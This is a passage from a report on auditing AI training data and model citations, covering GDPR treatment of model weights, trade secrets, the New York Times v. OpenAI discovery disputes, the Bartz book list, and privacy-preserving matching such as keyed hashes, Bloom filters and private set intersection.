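The researchers also showed that the method could estimate how much each source had contributed. They trained models on different mixtures of court decisions from Delaware and Arizona, then compared the output with five candidate mixtures. The right mixture scored highest in all three cases, but in one the margin was only 0.833 to 0.828. The researchers write that an attacker could infer the exact proportions, which seems too strong a claim given so few candidates and such a small margin. But even a rough estimate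 could be sensitive if the sources were two hospitals or two competing companies.

### Personal data in the weights

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about any identified or identifiable living person, but not anonymous information. Keane's illness is clearly personal data in the memo, but authorities have disagreed about whether it remains personal data after training has turned the memo into adjustments to billions of weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself.

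The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view that December after a request from Ireland. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract the personal data of people in the training data from the model, or obtain such data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. National authorities must decide this case by case, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

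Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, a law firm's summary, adds that the assessment covers whether someone could single out a person or link information about them. A code such as 48213 could make linking much easier, even though it contains no name.

The EDPB is stricter about models designed to provide personal data from their training data, which it says can't be anonymous. One of its examples is a model designed to reply with such data when a user asks about a specific person. The opinion doesn't discuss source citation, but active indexing trains a model to answer questions about named people in named documents. A developer that used active indexing on memos like this one could hardly claim that the model was anonymous.

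If the model isn't anonymous, the developer needs a legal basis for training and running it. Most developers would probably rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that they have a genuine purpose, that no less intrusive method would achieve it, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The last condition depends partly on what those people could expect, including whether they knew their data was online, and Keane didn't know hers was. Information about her illness is also health data, which the GDPR prohibits anyone from processing unless a specific exception applies.

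If another company offers the model to its own customers, the EDPB expects that company to check that the developer didn't unlawfully process personal data to create the model, and to consider where the data came from. A model that cites its sources would make this check easier, but it would also make it harder for the company to claim ignorance after a customer had seen the memo's title.

Later developments have been more favourable to developers. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on public posts by its adult users, and accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interest. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that developers who find leftover sensitive data in a training set could keep it if removing it took disproportionate effort. They would have to prevent the data from affecting output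 or reaching other people. A developer whose model answered questions about Keane's treatment would not meet that condition.

### Asking for erasure

The GDPR already gives people a limited right to provenance. Keane can ask the developer what data it holds about her and for any available information about where that data came from. If the developer processed her data unlawfully, she can also ask the developer to erase it. The developer normally has a month to respond.

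The developer can easily delete the memo from a retrieval database, a tracing tool's index or the list of titles the model is allowed to cite, but none of these steps changes the model's weights. If the developer only removes the title from the list, the model may still describe Keane's treatment and cite another document for it, which would make the leak harder to discover.

Retraining the model without the memo would be the surest remedy, but it is far too expensive to do for a single request. The developer could instead filter the output or use unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove particular knowledge. Wei and colleagues suggest using their set of biographies to test unlearning methods, because removing one person's details without damaging anything else requires precision.

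A developer may also object that it can't find one person's data among billions of weights. This objection is weaker if the model has just output the identifier of the document that contains the data.

### Trade secrets and confidential information

The company will probably worry most about the price. Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American law sets similar conditions. The unprotected folder could weaken the company's claim, though a court might overlook one employee's mistake if the company normally protected its files well.

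Disclosure can destroy a trade secret even if the owner did nothing wrong, but a limited disclosure may not. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court accepted that information posted online could remain secret if the posting was so obscure or brief that the relevant people didn't learn of it, but the code in that case had spread too widely. By the same reasoning, an answer to a student in Brazil might leave the £40 million secret intact, while an answer to a bidder would make it nearly worthless in the negotiation.

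No court seems to have decided whether the price becomes "readily accessible" once anyone can get it from a public chatbot after enough attempts. The answer may depend on how the memo leaks. Its title reveals the plan to sell, but the price stays secret until somebody uses the title to ask for it or a tracing tool displays the passage that contains it.

A claim against the developer would depend largely on what the developer knew. At first, the memo is one document among billions, and probably nobody at the developer has read it. Once the company sends the developer a citation of the memo, the developer can no longer say it didn't know.

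English law, which Irish courts have largely followed on this point, also offers a claim for breach of confidence. *Coco v. A. N. Clark* (1968) requires confidential information, a duty to keep it confidential, and unauthorised use. The duty can arise without a contract. In *Spycatcher* (1988), Lord Goff imagined an electric fan blowing an obviously confidential document out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picked it up would have to keep its contents confidential.

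A crawler collects pages without examining their contents. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that a person normally has to know that information is confidential to be liable for misusing it. A developer's list of titles could become evidence of that knowledge, particularly if an entry began with "Confidential".

The supplier has a contract with the manufacturer but not with the developer, so it would probably sue the manufacturer for letting the discount become known, and might use the model's citation as evidence. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to hope nobody notices the leak, even though Keane and the supplier would both want to know about it.

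### How exposure can help the owner

A leak is often worse when nobody notices it. Without the citation, the manufacturer might never learn that a crawler had copied the memo, and the other ways of finding out are poor. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method to identify training documents by querying commercial models, but it only works for text a model has memorised. The traps proposed in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) are meant to avoid that limitation, but few people would plant them in an internal memo. Huang, Wu and colleagues note that owners can't mark data that has already leaked or force an uncooperative developer to prove what it used.

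Once the company has seen the citation, it can close the folder, rethink its negotiating position, warn the supplier and ask the developer to remove the memo. The GDPR also normally requires it to report a breach of personal data to the authority within 72 hours of discovering it. If the risk to Keane is high, the company has to tell her as well.

The model can reveal the memo to people who would never have found the folder, although a defender of citation could argue that this reveals nothing new because the memo was already on the open web. The folder was open for only one weekend, at an address that nobody had reason to visit, while the model can go on answering questions about the memo for years.

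The case for having models name their sources is much stronger when the owner has already published the text. A novelist loses nothing if a model names her novel. But a manufacturer with a private memo about a secret sale benefits from a citation only if it sees the citation before a bidder does, and to look for one, it would have to ask another company's chatbot about the sale. It would be safer for the developer to answer the manufacturer's enquiry privately, after checking that the manufacturer already has the memo, and to show the title to no one else.

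## Court-ordered inspection of training data and chat logs

Developers seldom let outsiders examine their training data unless a court makes them, so the most thorough copyright audits take place in lawsuits. In the United States, they happen during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The news publishers suing OpenAI have used discovery to search its training data and millions of ChatGPT conversations, nearly all by people with no connection to the case.

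### A room in San Francisco

In February 2024, the *New York Times* asked OpenAI for a list of everything in its training datasets. OpenAI instead offered to let the publishers' lawyers and experts inspect the data. That September, OpenAI told Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. She ordered an inspection in a San Francisco room that the lawyers call a sandbox, where OpenAI supplied the laptops. A protective order restricts who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

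In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection and of searches that OpenAI shut down. They also say that OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines in November 2024. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI blames the loss on a change of setup that the publishers had requested. It says the publishers had mistakenly stored their results on a temporary drive and only needed to run the searches again.

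The publishers' main accusation is that OpenAI could have run the searches itself. They say Giraffe, an internal OpenAI project meant to stop its models from reproducing training text, had tools for finding their articles in the data. They learned the details in April 2026, after Wang ordered an OpenAI employee to testify a second time. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied by accusing the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case". The public copy of the motion omits most of the employee's testimony, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

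The inspection produced evidence about individual articles. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI says the publishers' experts claim that it trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case. At the statutory minimum of $750 each, the other 4.5 million would be worth about $3.4 billion in damages, so the experts' method for deciding that two texts match matters a great deal.

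The *Times* and the *Daily News* want Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial only on articles that closely match the defendants' copies. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. For example, the sentence "The town closed its only bridge on Monday" contains six three-word sequences. If the copy has "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", five of the six match, or 83%. If it has "last" instead of "only", three match, or 50%. The rule works well for a stored copy with small changes, but a paraphrase would fail it. The publishers would leave articles below the threshold to a jury.

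Discovery can also show how a developer got its copy of a work, including the licence terms, which a model's citation would not show. PPC Land reports that OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research and education. OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on the collection, according to PayAuthors.

### The order to keep deleted chats

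The publishers wanted OpenAI's chat logs because training data can't show what ChatGPT told its users. OpenAI normally kept a conversation for 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered the company to preserve all log data that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted.

Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered conversations that people delete for other reasons, such as those about their health or their marriages. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September.

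The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the order. They also say it had compressed tens of billions of other conversations, making them unsearchable.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and accepted 20 million after OpenAI objected to the cost. OpenAI then proposed to search those conversations itself and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers. Judge Wang refused, and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in November 2025.

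In a letter asking her to reconsider, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers' own expert had expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations to contain relevant output:

20,000,000 × 0.001% = 200

20,000,000 × 0.006% = 1,200

The publishers would therefore receive almost 20 million irrelevant conversations to find at most 1,200 relevant ones. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that OpenAI wouldn't collect all this data if it really cared about privacy.

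Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he thought users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they had "voluntarily disclosed" to the company. The law firm Pearl Cohen lists three safeguards he found sufficient: the reduction from billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. He also agreed with Wang that conversations that contain no copied text can be relevant, because they may support OpenAI's fair use defence (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)).

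Another good reason to produce the whole sample is that if OpenAI had selected the conversations, the publishers would have seen only what its search found, with no way to check what it missed.

Stein's reasoning about voluntary disclosure applies less well to people mentioned in someone else's conversation. Suppose an assistant at the Irish manufacturer had pasted the memo about the Leeds plant into ChatGPT to shorten it. The log would describe Orla Keane's cancer treatment, although she had disclosed nothing to OpenAI. Even with her name removed, she could still be identified as the finance director of a company that is selling a factory in Leeds.

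### Removing the identifying details

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions:

19 billion ÷ 20 million = 950 per conversation

Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before fact discovery ended. The publishers said that even this version concealed some of their names and web addresses, which are among the first things an auditor would search for. A redaction tool can easily damage this kind of evidence, because a reporter's byline looks like any other personal name.

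The publishers also found that OpenAI had, since June 2023, held 78 million conversations with identifying details already removed. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predated a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and news articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

### What the experts found

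OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. That is very low, but ChatGPT has many users, and ten billion conversations at 1.2 per million would include about 12,000 reproductions.

These results come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is one side's argument. According to the memorandum, the rates found by the publishers' experts ranged from 0.02 per million for The Intercept to 1.1 per million for the *Times* and the *Daily News*. The longest passages it reports had 29 and 43 words. Researchers who study memorisation usually require about 37 words to count a passage as memorised.

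Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI gives these results:

| Whose experts | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Prompts about 710 random articles, with more than 68,000 outputs | No reproductions |
| OpenAI | More than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| *Times*, *Daily News* and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, some to models not available to the public | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

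Small percentages can still mean many articles. The *Times* alone claims about six million, and 2% of those would be 120,000.

The publishers argue that the sample of conversations is skewed. OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. They have asked Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. In September, they held back their claims about ChatGPT's output until he decides that motion.

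The replacements alone are unlikely to have hidden a high rate of word-for-word copying. If OpenAI replaced two million conversations, and reproductions were 100 times as common in the originals as in the rest of the sample, the rate for the full sample would be about 13 per million. The objection is stronger for web searches, because this sample is the publishers' main evidence of how ChatGPT used the articles it fetched.

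OpenAI's filter probably doesn't explain the low count either. PPC Land reports that both sides' experts initially identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, apparently the sample plus the 88 million older logs. That is about 0.6 per million, though the experts may have searched the older logs less thoroughly.

A search for verbatim text misses most of what the publishers complain about. If ChatGPT tells a user in its own words that the town closed its bridge on 3 March, the search finds nothing, even if ChatGPT took the date from Publisher A's report. It also finds nothing if ChatGPT paraphrases the whole report, or fetches it and uses it without quoting it. OpenAI replies that nobody owns facts, and Stein has already ruled that a summary doesn't infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with the article. But a close paraphrase can share more than that, and the figure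 of 24 doesn't measure how often ChatGPT writes one.

The sample also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs from the API, the service other companies use to build products on its models, and that it denied having control over its business customers' logs.

### The list of books in *Bartz*

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* gave authors a much simpler way to check. In 2025, the parties put a list of about 480,000 books on a website where anyone could search by title, author or publisher. They compiled the list from records of the files that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, not by questioning or testing Claude. They then removed duplicates and checked the books against US copyright registrations.

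An author who found their book on the list learned that Anthropic had downloaded a pirated copy and that the book qualified for a share of the settlement. Unlike extraction, the list worked as well for an obscure novel as for a bestseller. But it didn't show whether Anthropic had trained a model on the book, because the claim Anthropic settled was about downloading.

A book missing from the class action's list could still have been among the more than seven million files that Anthropic downloaded. To be listed, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, as well as a sufficiently early US copyright registration. Many foreign and self-published authors had never registered their copyrights. The list also left out the Books3 collection, which Anthropic had copied too. Judge Alsup had refused to include Books3 in the class action, partly because its files often lacked reliable title and author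 information.

### Inspection compared with citations

| | Training data inspection | Chat log inspection | *Bartz* list | Model citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | All the data that the developer kept and produced | A sample of conversations | Qualifying books from two pirate libraries | Documents with identifiers |
| Reliability | High for close copies, low for paraphrases | High for exact wording if the sample is sound | High for downloading, none for training | About a third correct for scientific papers in Huang and colleagues' test |
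| Cost | Very high for both sides | Very high for both sides | Nothing for an author who searches it | Low for the user, high for the developer |
| Who sees private text | Lawyers and experts | Lawyers and experts | Nobody, since it lists published books | Potentially any user |
| Use without suing | No | No | Yes, once it was online | Yes, if the model is public |

Inspection is more reliable mainly because the auditor compares the actual texts, but the results still depend on people paid by one side. OpenAI reports that plaintiffs in the litigation withdrew a study in October 2026 after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded the research without disclosing this.

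Almost no individual author could afford this kind of inspection. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery. The publishers describe repeated cross-country trips by lawyers and experts, and they want OpenAI to pay for the trips. An author can ask a public chatbot about a book in a few minutes, though the developer must first train the model to cite its sources.

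An inspection exposes far more private text than a single citation does, but to far fewer people. An expert searching OpenAI's data for newspaper articles could come across the Leeds memo, including its price. The protective order would forbid the expert to pass it on, and a court could punish a breach, but no such order would bind a bidder who got the memo's title from a chatbot.

The *Bartz* list harmed privacy the least, and people could use it without suing anyone. But it existed only because three authors had already sued Anthropic, obtained its records through discovery and won a ruling against its pirated library.

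## Hashed identifiers, redaction and private matching

The *Bartz* list could name every title because the books were already published. For training data that also contains private documents, Huang and colleagues suggest hashing the identifiers, redacting some of them or filtering the data before training, but they leave all of this to future work.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces an entirely different one. In an example from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the phone number 123-456-7890 becomes 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate a text from the hash that a good function produces, so if a model cited the hash of "Draft terms for the sale of the Leeds plant", a reader couldn't work out the title from it.

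### Guessing the title

Hashing the title does not hide the text of the answer, which may still give the £40 million price. Readers can also link answers that share a hash, just as they could with a meaningless code such as 48213.

The title isn't safe either if someone can guess it. A bidder who suspects that the manufacturer is selling a factory could combine 100 openings such as "Draft terms for", 100 actions such as "the sale of", and the names of 1,000 towns, then hash every combination and look for a match:

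100 × 100 × 1,000 = 10 million titles

10 million ÷ 1 billion hashes per second = 0.01 seconds

A single modern graphics card can work at that speed. A match would give the bidder the title and confirm that the developer has the memo. In a 2012 FTC post, Ed Felten, then the agency's chief technologist, described the same attack on US Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible numbers, and a laptop of that era could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

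Hashing the memo's whole text would be safer, but not against someone who already knows most of it. If the bidder had an earlier draft with the price left blank, they could try every price from £1 million to £100 million, in steps of £100,000, in fewer than 1,000 guesses.

A novelist can use the same method for a good purpose by hashing the title of her own book and looking for the result among a model's citations. A plain hash can't stop the bidder without also stopping her, because both are testing a title they already have in mind.

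### Keyed hashes and who holds the key

A keyed hash mixes a secret number, the key, into the calculation:

code = H(key, title)

Without the key, the bidder can't calculate the code even for a correct guess. Trying every possible 128-bit key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

The added number has to stay secret. In the comments under Felten's post, one reader suggested a "salt", a random value that systems often store next to the hash. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that a known salt only prevents an attacker from computing the hashes in advance, and that trying a billion guesses would still be quick. Felten agreed that the method needs a secret.

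If the developer holds the key, it can answer an author's enquiry immediately, but it can also lie, and any employee with access to the key can test guesses. A regulator would have less reason to lie, but it would need enough staff to answer thousands of authors. An escrow agent, a third party that uses the key only under agreed conditions, could answer only courts and owners who show that they have the document.

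Giving the key to someone else achieves little if the developer keeps a table of documents and their codes. The developer could delete the table after training, but would then struggle to find a document that someone asked it to erase.

A leaked key would let anyone test guesses against every code the model has cited. If the model learned those codes in training, replacing them would require retraining it. The developer could avoid retraining by teaching the model internal identifiers and using separate software to convert each one into a public code. That software could also use a different key for each recipient, so that an auditor and a bidder who compared their answers couldn't match the codes.

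Members of the public could get a new code with every answer. An auditor would need codes that stay the same across answers, because a count of citations is of little use unless the auditor knows which ones refer to the same document. Converting identifiers into codes works only if the developer keeps the weights private, since anyone running the model on their own computer could skip that step.

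| What the reader sees | Can the reader read the title? | Can the reader test a guess? | Can the reader link answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keyed hash | No | Only with the key | Yes |
| Keyed hash, different for each recipient | No | Only with the key | Only answers that use the same recipient's key |
| New random code for each answer | No | No | Not by the code |

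### How long the codes must be

Two documents can end up with the same code by accident. Among n documents there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of sharing a code of b bits. The expected number of shared codes is therefore about n²/2ᵇ⁺¹. For a billion documents:

32 bits: (10⁹)² ÷ 2³³ ≈ 116 million pairs

64 bits: (10⁹)² ÷ 2⁶⁵ ≈ 0.03 pairs

With 32-bit codes, about one document in five would share its code with another, and an auditor could easily accuse the developer of using a work it had not used. With 64-bit codes, the chance that even one pair of documents in the whole collection shares a code is only about 3%.

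A 64-bit code is good enough against accidental matches but not against a dishonest developer. The developer could make trivial changes, such as adding spaces, to a disputed document and a harmless one until a version of each had the same code. This would take roughly nine billion hashes, or nine seconds at the assumed speed of a billion hashes per second. The developer could then show the auditor the harmless document. A 256-bit code would prevent this but would be harder for a model to learn.

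### What opaque codes cost in accuracy

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, replacing surname codes with random ones lowered first-choice accuracy from 47.3% to 39.8%. But those figures cover only the questions that the model answered correctly, and it answered more questions correctly with random codes (95.9% compared with 88.8%). The shares of all questions with both a right answer and a right source are closer:

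Surname codes: 0.888 × 0.473 ≈ 42.0%

Random codes: 0.959 × 0.398 ≈ 38.2%

Khalifa and colleagues think a model connects a fact with a word fragment such as "rog" more easily than with a digit such as "3".

The loss was much larger when Huang and colleagues used real scientific papers. They trained a model with one billion weights on papers followed by different kinds of identifier, then gave it the text of a paper and ranked the identifiers by the probability the model assigned to each.

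| Identifier | First choice right (%) | Right one in the top ten (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 53.3 | 75.3 |
| Keywords from an automatic hierarchy of topics | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| Subject area, then keywords | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Keywords, then subject area | 26.7 | 45.3 |
| Number based on the paper's meaning | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Title, with no training on the papers | 9.7 | 46.3 |

Papers on similar subjects had numbers that began with the same digits. A hash has no such pattern and might do just as badly. But the model was small, and it saw each identifier only at the end of a paper, a method that works poorly for titles too. No published experiment seems to have tried hashes with active indexing, the method that gave Huang and colleagues their best citations.

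Compact codes may compare better with titles when the corpus is too large for the model to memorise every title. Random codes would still use a lot of the model's capacity. To pick out one document from a billion, the model has to learn about 30 bits that it can't predict from the text, which adds up to about 30 billion bits for all the documents. In a model with seven billion weights, that is more than four bits per weight, and the model also needs those weights for everything else.

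A developer can avoid most of this loss by training the model on titles and converting them to codes afterwards. But the titles are then in the weights, and a user may be able to extract them with a cleverly worded question.

### When a code is still personal data

FTC staff warned in July 2024 that hashing doesn't make personal data anonymous, citing earlier FTC cases against two companies. Nomi tracked shoppers by hashes of their phones' hardware numbers, which identified returning phones as well as the original numbers would have. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing and learn which Facebook users had looked for counselling. An AI developer that advertised its hashed citations as anonymous might face a similar complaint.

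Under European law, replacing an identifier with a code is pseudonymisation if linking the code back to a person requires extra information kept separately. The EDPB (2025) adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation that January. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, the draft treats coded data as personal even if a different organisation holds the extra information. The draft recommends keyed functions or encryption, with secrets that are hard to guess.

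The EU's highest court took a less strict view in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors. It gave the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key linking the two. According to Mondaq, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argued that the coded comments were always personal data because the key existed. The court held that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it, so the same comments could be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte.

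The SRB still had to tell commenters to whom their comments would be sent. The court assessed this duty from the SRB's position at the time of collection, when the SRB knew who had written each comment.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, applies the ruling in detail. Under the draft, a code that someone can easily reverse is clearly not anonymous, which rules out plain hashes of guessable titles. A contract that forbids the recipient from identifying anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only support technical measures. An escrow agreement would therefore need technical measures too.

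Under this draft, the developer in the Leeds example would almost certainly hold personal data, because it can look up the memo and find Orla Keane's name. An independent auditor who received only keyed codes and citation counts might not hold personal data. But if the auditor worked on the developer's instructions, the test would be whether the developer could identify someone from the data.

A public chatbot's answers could reach Keane's colleagues or an investigative journalist, both of whom the draft mentions as possibly able to identify someone. Replacing the memo's title with a code wouldn't prevent identification if the answer itself describes Keane.

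The law may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of the court's approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. MLex (2026) reports that the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, later welcomed the removal of that change as a "smart approach", arguing that a new definition would create legal uncertainty. The EDPB was still working on its pseudonymisation guidelines in February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, 2026). Its consultation on the draft anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

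### Leaving documents out

A developer could give sensitive documents no identifiers. The title of a sensitive memo, for example, would then never appear in a citation, but the model could still state a price given in the memo.

Redacting a title only when the model cites it can reveal more than the developer intends. If an answer about the Leeds plant ended with "source withheld", and the software used those words only for sensitive documents, the reader would learn that a sensitive document about the plant exists. To hide this, the software would have to withhold many harmless sources too, which would make the citations less useful to everyone.

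An auditor learns nothing about documents without identifiers and can't tell whether the developer omitted the identifiers to protect privacy or to hide a pirate archive. As a safeguard, an inspector could be allowed to open a random sample of these documents. A sample of 300 would contain no pirated books about 5% of the time if 1% of the documents were pirated books, and about 74% of the time if 0.1% were.

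The developer could instead give identifiers only to an approved list of public sources. The memo was briefly on the open web, so "public" would have to mean that somebody intended to publish the text, as with a news site, a journal or a publisher's catalogue. This is safer than filtering out sensitive documents, because a filter has to recognise the memo to protect it, whereas with an approved list any document the software doesn't recognise gets no identifier. However, the auditor would learn only about sources on the list, so a dishonest developer could hide disputed sources by leaving them off.

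Of these measures, only filtering the memo out before training also keeps the price and Keane's illness out of the model. But a filter that finds 99% of a million private documents still misses 10,000. Removing only the names isn't enough either. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both and so can be identified without a name.

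When a developer filters text out of its training data, an auditor has nothing to find in the model. That is the right result for training, but the developer may still have the memo in its raw data. A developer could also claim to have filtered out a pirate archive and train on it anyway, and probably only an inspection or a successful extraction would expose the lie.

### A searchable record without the text

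In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) propose that developers publish a compact record that lets people check whether a passage was in the training data. Their version uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a passage, the software calculates several hashes of it. Each hash points to one bit, which the software sets to 1. To check a passage, the software calculates the same hashes and looks at the bits they point to. If any of those bits is 0, the passage is not in the record. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although other passages could have set the same bits.

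For n passages, m bits and k hashes per passage, the chance of a false match is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits per passage. With ten hashes, the formula gives about one false match in 800. They aimed for one in 1,000 and measured seven in 10,000. Their filter for the Pile, an open 825-gigabyte training set, takes up 27 gigabytes, and a single machine built it in about 12 hours.

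The software cuts each document into 50-character passages that don't overlap. To check a text, it tries every run of 50 characters, because a passage could start anywhere in the text. Only a quotation of at least 99 characters is certain to contain a complete passage, so the software can miss shorter ones.

A text of 1,000 characters contains 951 runs of 50 characters, so with a false match rate of one in 1,000, about one run would match by chance. A real copy produces a chain of matches exactly 50 characters apart. The probability of three such matches in a row by chance, from any given starting point, is about one in a billion. When Marone and Van Durme checked *New York Times* articles published after the Pile was complete, they found isolated matches but no chains.

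The filter also detected text that probably shouldn't have been in the Pile. One language dataset had an overlap of about 8% with the Pile, although its publisher normally forbids redistribution. The researchers found some of that publisher's data on GitHub.

*StarCoder* (2023), which presents a code-writing model, describes a code editor add-on that uses a filter of this kind. The add-on quickly checks the model's output against a 26-gigabyte filter of the training data. This first check can also flag common snippets, so the user can then search a full index for the source.

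An auditor with such a filter learns whether particular wording was in the recorded data, but not which document it came from. The rest of the text stays hidden from anyone who can't guess it. Because the passages don't overlap, someone who has found one has to guess the next 50 characters all at once. Marone and Van Durme think that even a company with secret training data could publish a filter. But the bidder with the earlier draft of the memo could test 1,000 prices in the sentence that states the board's limit. The developer couldn't limit such guesses if people could download the filter. It could if it kept the filter on its own server, but then it would see every text that an author checked.

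A dishonest developer could build the filter from a copy of its data that leaves out the pirated books. It could also paraphrase the books before training, which would remove nearly all the matches. Marone and Van Durme add that a developer could use the filter to change a model's output until it no longer triggers a plagiarism check.

### Matching works in private

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items they have in common without showing each other the rest. Web browsers use similar methods to check whether a password has leaked without sending the password to anyone. The manufacturer could use private set intersection to check whether the developer has the memo, without showing the memo to a developer that may never have seen it.

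Both sides first cut their texts into passages and convert each passage into a large number h. The manufacturer chooses a secret number a, and the developer chooses a secret number b. They then take these steps:

1. The manufacturer sends hᵃ for each passage in the memo.
2. The developer raises each of these to the power b and returns the results in the same order.
3. The developer also sends hᵇ for every passage in its training data.
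4. The manufacturer raises each of those to the power a and looks for matches.

If both sides have the same passage, they get the same number for it, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. Each side keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes it practically impossible to recover h.

The manufacturer learns which of its passages are in the training data, and roughly how large the data is. The developer learns only how many passages the manufacturer checked. The main burden is the size of the developer's list. Even one 32-byte number for each of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's 3.2 billion documents would take up about 102 gigabytes, and a list of passages would be many times larger. The developer could reuse the same list for every owner.

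The developer can't see which book an author is asking about, so it can't decide to lie about that particular book. But the developer can still leave a whole pirate archive out of the list, and the method doesn't check whether the list is complete.

Owners can cheat too. The bidder could submit guessed sentences from the memo, and the developer couldn't tell they were guesses, so it would have to rely on someone else to check ownership, such as a copyright registry that certified the numbers for each work. The manufacturer wouldn't want to register its memo publicly, so it would probably have to show it in confidence to a notary or regulator.

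### Proofs about the training record

A developer can commit to a record of its training data without publishing the record. It hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. If it publishes that hash when it releases the model, it can't later add or remove a document without changing the hash.

To prove that a particular document is in the record, the developer shows the auditor the hashes that connect it to the published hash. For 3.2 billion documents, this takes about 32 hashes, or one kilobyte. If the developer has sorted the documents by hash, it can also prove that a document is missing by showing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. The auditor sees only a few hashes from the rest of the record, but if a neighbouring document's hash is a plain one, the auditor could guess the document's text and check the guess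 against the hash.

The published hash doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the recorded documents and nothing else. In principle, the developer could prove this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The calculation here would be the training run that produces the model's exact weights from the recorded documents. Researchers have done this for small neural networks, but it takes far more computing than the training itself and isn't practical for a large language model.

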